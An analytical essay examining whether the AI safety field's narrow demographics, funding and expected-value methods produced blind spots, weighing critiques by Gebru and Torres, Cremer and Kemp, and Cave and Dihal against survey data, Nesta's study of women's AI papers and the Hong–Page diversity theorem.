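Surveys suggest that people in AI safety tend to share a sex, a language and technical training, but the evidence that they share politics is weaker. It is harder to show that this shared background created blind spots. Members can know about a problem and still decide that another matters more. That decision reflects a blind spot only if it depended on who the members were rather than on good reasons.

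### What the critics allege

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make the broadest accusation. In a 2024 paper, they say that a bundle of movements drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for these movements, which are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists, such as Ben Goertzel, hope that people will colonise space and re-engineer the universe.

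Gebru and Torres trace the goal of AGI to the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a web page of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, summarises the steps in their argument. Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Some of them also developed the idea of transcending humanity, which became transhumanism. By the 1990s, new technology seemed to offer improvement within a single generation, and transhumanists came to see AGI as a route to it. Gebru and Torres also see the old prejudices in the later movements, for example in those movements' preoccupation with IQ.

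In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Torres, Gebru described the founding of OpenAI as "Saviorism by this really homogeneous group of people". She said that talk of saving humanity suits billionaires because it lets them treat racial discrimination in their own factories as a small concern.

Much of this criticism is aimed at companies and their backers. Gebru and Torres see them as closely linked to safety researchers, since both groups expect AGI to bring utopia or catastrophe and have shared some donors. But how OpenAI treats its contractors is poor evidence of what an alignment researcher at a university has overlooked.

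Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) from inside the field of existential risk. Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They criticise a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermism often requires people to choose whatever is best for the far future.

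Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under that definition, extinction in a nuclear war is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years in which people live fairly and sustainably but invent little. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would reject this, and they cite the World Transhumanist Association survey in which 90% of respondents were male as a sign of how narrow the approach's support is. They admit that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist ideas if asked.

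In *The Whiteness of AI*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argue that films, stock photographs and product designs mostly present intelligent machines as white. One possible reason is that white people make most of these portrayals. Another is that Western culture associates intelligence, professionalism and power with white people, so anyone who imagines a machine with those qualities imagines a white one. Dihal told the University of Cambridge that people may trust such machines too much as a result, which could be dangerous for those who are not white. Cave and Dihal also warn that the images could misdirect people's concern about AI. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers say the whiteness of AI in pop culture* (2020), they think a belief in colour-blindness keeps Silicon Valley from examining the problem.

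Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objected that AI is in essence the automation of mathematics and logic. That is a fair description of the software, but Cave and Dihal were writing about how people picture AI. Park's *More than Skin Deep* (2021) gave a more useful reply, arguing that more diverse hiring could not by itself undo the white framing of AI, and Cave and Dihal agreed in *Race and AI* (2021). If they are right, membership is only part of the cause, since a more varied group who grew up with the same films might picture much the same machines.

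The table lists the five alleged omissions.

| Omission | What the critics say the field neglects | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Present discrimination | False arrests after errors in face recognition, the use of AI against refugees, biased systems | Gebru and Torres; Cave and Dihal |
| Labour | Traumatised content workers, artists whose work companies take without permission, displaced employees | Gebru and Torres |
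| Concentrated power | Control of AI by a few companies and very rich people, some of whom fund the field | Gebru and Torres; Cremer and Kemp |
| Non-Western views | Other traditions of thinking about nature and future generations | Gebru and Torres |
| Who gets to decide | Whose values define a good future, and who may take risks on everyone's behalf | Cremer and Kemp |

### Does it matter where an idea came from?

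An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which is still valid. Similarly, AGI could be dangerous even if the history that Gebru and Torres tell is entirely correct. Cremer and Kemp concede that the unpopularity of the techno-utopian approach is no evidence for or against its philosophy, but they write that relying on it alone is risky.

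The field's origins make agreement among its members weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them have read Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Suppose n people each estimate a risk, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ because they read the same books and learned from one another. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is 100/30.7, or about three. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among AI safety researchers.

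Agreement from people with a different background should therefore count for more. The worry is older than the Extropians: Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about keeping an "ultraintelligent" machine docile. More recently, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, began to warn that it could cause human extinction. At a Truthdig event, Gebru acknowledged that neither belonged to the TESCREAL movements. She knew Bengio and was surprised by the change.

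She also thinks they got the idea from people who did belong. By her account, Bengio became alarmed after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, and a former student of Hinton's had co-founded OpenAI. Their judgement was therefore only partly independent, but both men knew the technology better than almost anyone and could have rejected the argument, as Bengio's brother did. Their agreement counts against the idea that only a transhumanist could find the danger plausible. It is much weaker evidence that the field has no demographic blind spot, because Turing, Good, Hinton and Bengio were all men with technical training.

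Being unusual may also have helped the founders see the danger early. Torres remembers that longtermists struggled to interest Hinton and Bengio in superintelligence. Gebru remembers many AI researchers laughing when Elon Musk compared AI to summoning the devil. If the risk is real, mainstream researchers had the blind spot, and a group that already took superhuman machines seriously was well placed to notice the danger. But being open to strange possibilities did not necessarily help the founders pick the right ones. Transhumanists were just as early to expect molecular nanotechnology and the revival of frozen bodies, and neither has arrived.

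Their background did not lead all of them to fear AGI, either. Torres divides the TESCREAL movements into "doomers" and "accelerationists", who want to build AGI as fast as possible. In Torres's account, the two camps hope for much the same future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. A shared background can explain why both camps consider AGI the most important subject in the world, but not why the doomers fear it.

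James Hughes, who had spent years fighting libertarians inside transhumanism, objected to describing the whole movement as reactionary. In 2023, after the acronym had begun to circulate but before the full paper appeared, he and Eli Sennesh published *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They shared some of the objections to these philosophies and to Silicon Valley's elites, but thought that Gebru and Torres had connected people and institutions the way conspiracy theorists do, and had ignored the progressive wing of each movement. They also feared that condemning all these ideas together would discourage the left from thinking about future technology when it badly needed to. The two returned to the argument in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan also questions whether we can learn anything from the label about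 the people building AI.

Hughes and Sennesh have good evidence on politics. The World Transhumanist Association leaned left, and effective altruists lean even further left. But the connections that Gebru and Torres describe are also real. Most of the seven labels fit Yudkowsky or Bostrom at some point, and friends can share mailing lists, offices and donors without conspiring. Hughes and Sennesh's reply also does not rebut the demographic criticism, because the association was as male as its rivals. Its progressive wing offered a variety of opinions about tax and welfare but included few women.

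Outsiders tried to correct the field. By the mid-1990s journalists were accusing the Extropians of neglecting inequality, and AI ethics researchers have studied discrimination throughout AI safety's growth. Cremer and Kemp raised their objections from within two of the field's best-known institutes. Critics can fairly say that these corrections had little effect. AI safety had its own forums, donors and career advice, as Ahmed and colleagues have described, so its members could do well without persuading anyone else. Gebru recalls that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, he called them minuscule compared with his own.

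Hinton's answer, as she reports it, shows a difference in priorities rather than an oversight, since he had heard of the problem. Membership surveys cannot settle whether his ranking was right, because that depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is.

### Which groups worry about AI?

In polls, men and women differ in their views of AI, and so do people in different countries, as we would expect if background affects which dangers people notice.

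Americans have become more worried about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%. Pew's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which women were more pessimistic than men about AI's effects over the next 20 years.

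*The Gender Trust Gap in AI* (George and Manalese, 2025) gives detailed figures from a poll of Californians, which are useful here because much of the field's history took place in California.

| Californians who | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI will improve the state's economy | 36% | 18% |
| Think AI will support them as voters and citizens | 41% | 25% |
| Support government use of AI for personal or community decisions | 16% | 8% |
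| Support government use of AI for safety and emergency services | 23% | 15% |
| Support required AI education in schools | 53% | 38% |

Political party made less difference. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed the federal government's use of AI in decisions that affected them. Women were also more likely than men to answer "don't know" to nearly all the questions on work and the economy. Part of the gap in optimism therefore reflects women's greater uncertainty, and the table does not show that twice as many women as men are alarmed.

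Concern also varies by country. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. In South Korea, only 16% were mainly concerned. Americans are heavily represented in AI safety and the American public is among the most worried, so a more international field would not necessarily be more worried.

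Research on other dangers makes the field's alarm about AI more surprising. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) asked about 1,500 Americans to rate 25 hazards, including nuclear waste and pesticides. White men gave lower ratings on average than white women or men and women of other races, a pattern psychologists call the white male effect. About 30% of the white men pulled their group's average down by rating the risks very low. These men tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than other people, and to trust experts and authorities more.

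In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), Kahan, Braman and colleagues looked for the cause in people's values. In their survey of 1,800 Americans, white men who valued hierarchy and individualism were the most sceptical about environmental and gun risks. Kahan and his colleagues argued that such men resist claims of danger that would discredit activities their standing depends on.

On this evidence, a group of mostly white, highly educated men who loved technology should have been unusually calm about AI. Many Extropians were calm, as Hughes complained. Those who became alarmed were exceptions, so the simple claim that privileged men fail to see danger does not fit them.

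Values explain part of the exception, since most effective altruists and alignment researchers lean left, unlike the 30% of white men who produced the effect. The rest may come from the kind of danger involved. The hazards in the 1994 study already existed, while superhuman AI in 2000 was a prediction that people had to believe before they could fear it. Among LessWrong readers, men found radical technology more plausible than women did. In the 2019 survey of effective altruists, men also rated AI risk higher as a cause than women did, the opposite of what the white male effect would suggest. The field's narrow membership may have made it quicker to believe in distant technology, and therefore to fear it. This is a guess based on a few surveys, but it fits them better than the idea that these men were generally blind to risk.

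None of these polls directly tests whether a narrow membership created blind spots. Splitting answers by sex groups white men with all other men, and worry about AI in daily life covers lost jobs, fraud and loneliness as well as extinction. The polls do support the premise that men and women, and people in different countries, view AI differently. But they give no reason to expect a more representative field to rank extinction higher or lower than the present one does.

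### Do women write different papers about AI?

A better test would look at what researchers choose to study. The British foundation Nesta attempted one in 2019 with *Gender Diversity in AI Research*. Its analysts collected nearly 1.4 million papers from arXiv, a public repository, and used some 2,250 keywords to find about 74,000 on AI. They estimated authors' sex from their names. Women were 13.8% of the AI authors, though 25.4% of the papers had at least one female author.

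The analysts turned each paper's summary into a list of numbers representing its vocabulary, giving more weight to distinctive words. They then measured how similar each pair of lists was. Within each subject, country and year, they checked whether papers with a woman author resembled one another more than they resembled papers by men alone.

Papers with women authors generally did differ from those without. The differences were statistically significant in 2012 and 2015 for machine learning and for research on AI and society, in the United States, Britain and Canada. In British papers on society, the most distinctive words in the work with women authors included "fairness", "gender", "mental" and "health". The blind-spot argument depends on differences of this kind, and this one is most relevant to present discrimination.

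Nesta's analysts called this part of the work experimental, and it has several weaknesses. They tested many combinations of subject, country and year, some of which would differ by chance. They left out China because the software was bad at inferring sex from Chinese names. The comparison also partly reflects team size, because larger teams are more likely to include a woman. If 13.8% of authors are women and teams form at random, a paper with one author has a 14% chance of including a woman, while a paper with five has a 52% chance. Large teams may well do more applied work regardless of their members' sex.

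Real teams do not form at random, either. In *Voices of Her*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied 78,000 AI researchers and found that they strongly tend to co-author papers with people of their own sex. They also found that papers with a woman as first author have a distinct linguistic style. Some of the difference in Nesta's vectors could therefore come from how people write about the same problem.

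The hardest question is why women work on the subjects they do. Nesta found them more active in research on society than in core machine learning, and University of Manchester's *The AI Thesis Network* reports a similar shortage of women in British doctoral theses on core technical subjects. Nesta's shorter account of its results, *How gender diverse is the workforce of AI research?*, points out that applied work has less prestige than theory, and that nobody knows how freely women move into it. If women choose fairness because they care more about it, recruiting more of them should change a field's agenda, but if they work on it because they are kept out of other subjects, that effect could disappear once those subjects open to them.

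Women who apply to train in AI safety also prefer governance more than men do, so the pattern may hold in that field. Nesta's result makes it plausible that the shortage of women reduced the field's attention to social questions, but the study is too weak to show by how much.

### Do diverse groups solve problems better?

Many people who argue for diversity rely on a theorem that the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published in 2004 in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

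In this model, a problem has a set of possible solutions, each with a value V, and a single best solution. Each problem solver has a rule φ, where φ(x) is the best solution that person can reach from a starting solution x. Solvers never make a solution worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and they can't improve on their own result, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x). Team members take turns, each starting from the last one's solution, until nobody can improve it.

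Hong and Page add three main conditions. No single solver can reach the best solution from every starting point. At any solution short of the best, at least one solver in the population can find an improvement. And one type of solver does better on average than all the others. Suppose we draw a pool of solvers from this population, with repeats allowed. Hong and Page proved that, for a large enough team and a much larger pool, a team chosen at random will almost certainly outperform a team of the same size made up of the pool's best individuals.

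A small example shows why. There are four solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. The table shows where each of three types of solver ends up.

| Starting point | Type P | Type Q | Type R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 points) | C | B | A |
| B (1 point) | C | B | D |
| C (2 points) | C | D | C |
| D (3 points) | D | D | D |
| Average points | 2.25 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose we want a team of ten from a pool with 100 people of each type. P does best individually, so the ten best individuals are all P. Together they get stuck at C just as a single P would, and the team averages 2.25 points. Ten people chosen at random have about a 98% chance of including a Q and someone of another type. Any such team reaches D from every starting point. From A, for example, Q moves to B and R moves from B to D.

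The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has very little mathematical content, because its conclusion is almost built into its assumptions. The "best" team consists of copies of one person, who add nothing to one another, while the random team is large enough to contain everyone it needs. The example supports her argument, since a team of one P and one Q also reaches D every time. Variety helps, but a team can have it without leaving out the best person. Thompson also disputed Hong and Page's computer simulations, because she thought randomness produced the results that they credited to diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity was the better explanation. Singer, Patrick Grim and others found in the same year that the result depends on the problem, and that teams of the best individuals can win when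 similar solutions have similar values.

Even without Thompson's objections, the theorem would lend the critics only limited support, because it concerns diversity of methods. Two men, one trained in law and the other in physics, may search for solutions more differently than a man and a woman with the same doctorate. For AI safety, the theorem is therefore a reason to recruit from more disciplines and to doubt MATS's practice of marking down applicants whose experience is far from the project. It supports recruiting more women only to the extent that women bring different methods.

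The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on V, the value of each solution. In Cremer and Kemp's view, people disagree about which futures are good, so one group's improvement may be another group's loss. A theorem about finding the best solution can't help people who disagree about what counts as best.

### Membership, funding or method?

The method used to compare causes best explains the neglect of present discrimination. Longtermists often use expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. Torres cites an estimate that the accessible universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> future people. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10<sup>24</sup> would be worth 10<sup>34</sup> lives on average. About 1.3 billion people now live in severe poverty of several kinds, and their needs are tiny by comparison. Anyone who accepts the calculation, whatever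 their sex or race, will rank discrimination far below extinction risk. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within their own lifetimes can reach a similar ranking without counting future people, because extinction would kill everyone now alive.

Background could still influence who finds such reasoning attractive, but among effective altruists in 2024, men were only slightly more inclined than others to fund longtermist causes. The early AI ethics conferences also had twice as many male authors as female, and these authors studied discrimination because they had set out to. A field's stated purpose seems to affect its agenda more than its sex ratio does.

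Narrow membership is the more likely cause of the blind spot about labour, though the traits that matter are country and occupation. At Truthdig's event, Gebru described Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output. One said he lost his family because of the mental state he was in after five months of the work. Someone who had done that job would already know about the problem without hearing it from an outside critic. AI safety recruits programmers, scientists and philosophers, and a count of its organisations in 2025 included none obviously based in Africa. Gebru's institute, which she set up to work with affected communities, has studied these workers. Money may have reinforced the omission, since many safety researchers work for companies that buy such labour. But the evidence is circumstantial, and expected-value reasoning would also have made labour a lower priority.

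Funding explains the field's neglect of concentrated power better than it explains the other omissions. *Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, lists donors who made their money in technology. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, founded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI and $55 million to establish a centre for research on security and technology. The Future of Life Institute started with $10 million from Musk. A researcher who depends on such donors has an obvious reason not to ask whether they have too much power. The highlights of a later edition (Cremer and Kemp 2024) add that the field's approach suits elites who are themselves contributing to the risk.

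The field noticed one version of the problem. OpenAI's founders worried that Google would control AGI, and responded by starting another company. Gebru sees this as part of a habit. She says that Musk warns of an apocalypse whenever someone else is ahead, and that he announced a new AI company soon after signing the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Funding seems to have influenced which remedies people tried more than which problems they could see. It also hasn't fully determined their opinions, since most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown, which would cost AI companies a great deal.

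Membership is the most natural explanation for the lack of non-Western views. The field has worked in English since the first Extropian mailing list, and most of its philosophers trained in Britain or America. Gebru points out that many peoples have long traditions of caring for nature and future generations, and asks why alternatives to longtermism should have to come from European thought. Torres reports leaving longtermism partly because reading scholars who were not white men made its vision of the future seem impoverished. The other two reasons were doubts about the philosophical arguments and a study of utopian movements that had turned violent. One person's change of mind is weak evidence, but it illustrates the mechanism the critics propose. AI ethics also had very few Chinese authors, so the lack of non-Western views has more to do with English-language research in general than with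 the Extropians.

The last omission, the question of who gets to decide, comes mostly from the researchers' method. A researcher who starts from a fixed idea of value and calculates the best action has no obvious need for a vote. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote that humanity should first reach safety and then take its time to reflect on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are in that plan, and how anyone can identify threats to humanity's potential before people have agreed on what that potential is. They also object to a paper in which Bostrom considered protecting against catastrophe with near-total surveillance, which some people would find worse than the risk.

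Politics may have contributed to blind spots, since the Extropians' creed treated democracy as something to outgrow until 1998. Recent history suggests that membership was not the main obstacle to new ideas about control. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp complained that Ord recommended research on making AGI safe when he could have recommended delaying or stopping AGI. Within three years, most of the researchers who answered AE Studio's survey wanted a slowdown, and the great majority of them were still men. If having too many men had caused the blind spot, it should have persisted while most researchers were still men.

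Cremer and Kemp want the public to take part in these decisions through surveys and deliberation. Some effective altruists reply that a donor who needed broad agreement could never support a neglected cause, as AI risk once was. This is a strong objection to putting research grants to a vote, but a weaker one to the main proposal, which concerns the policies that follow from the research. A foundation could keep funding work that most people find strange, while citizens decided whether to accept the surveillance, delays or risks that the researchers recommended.
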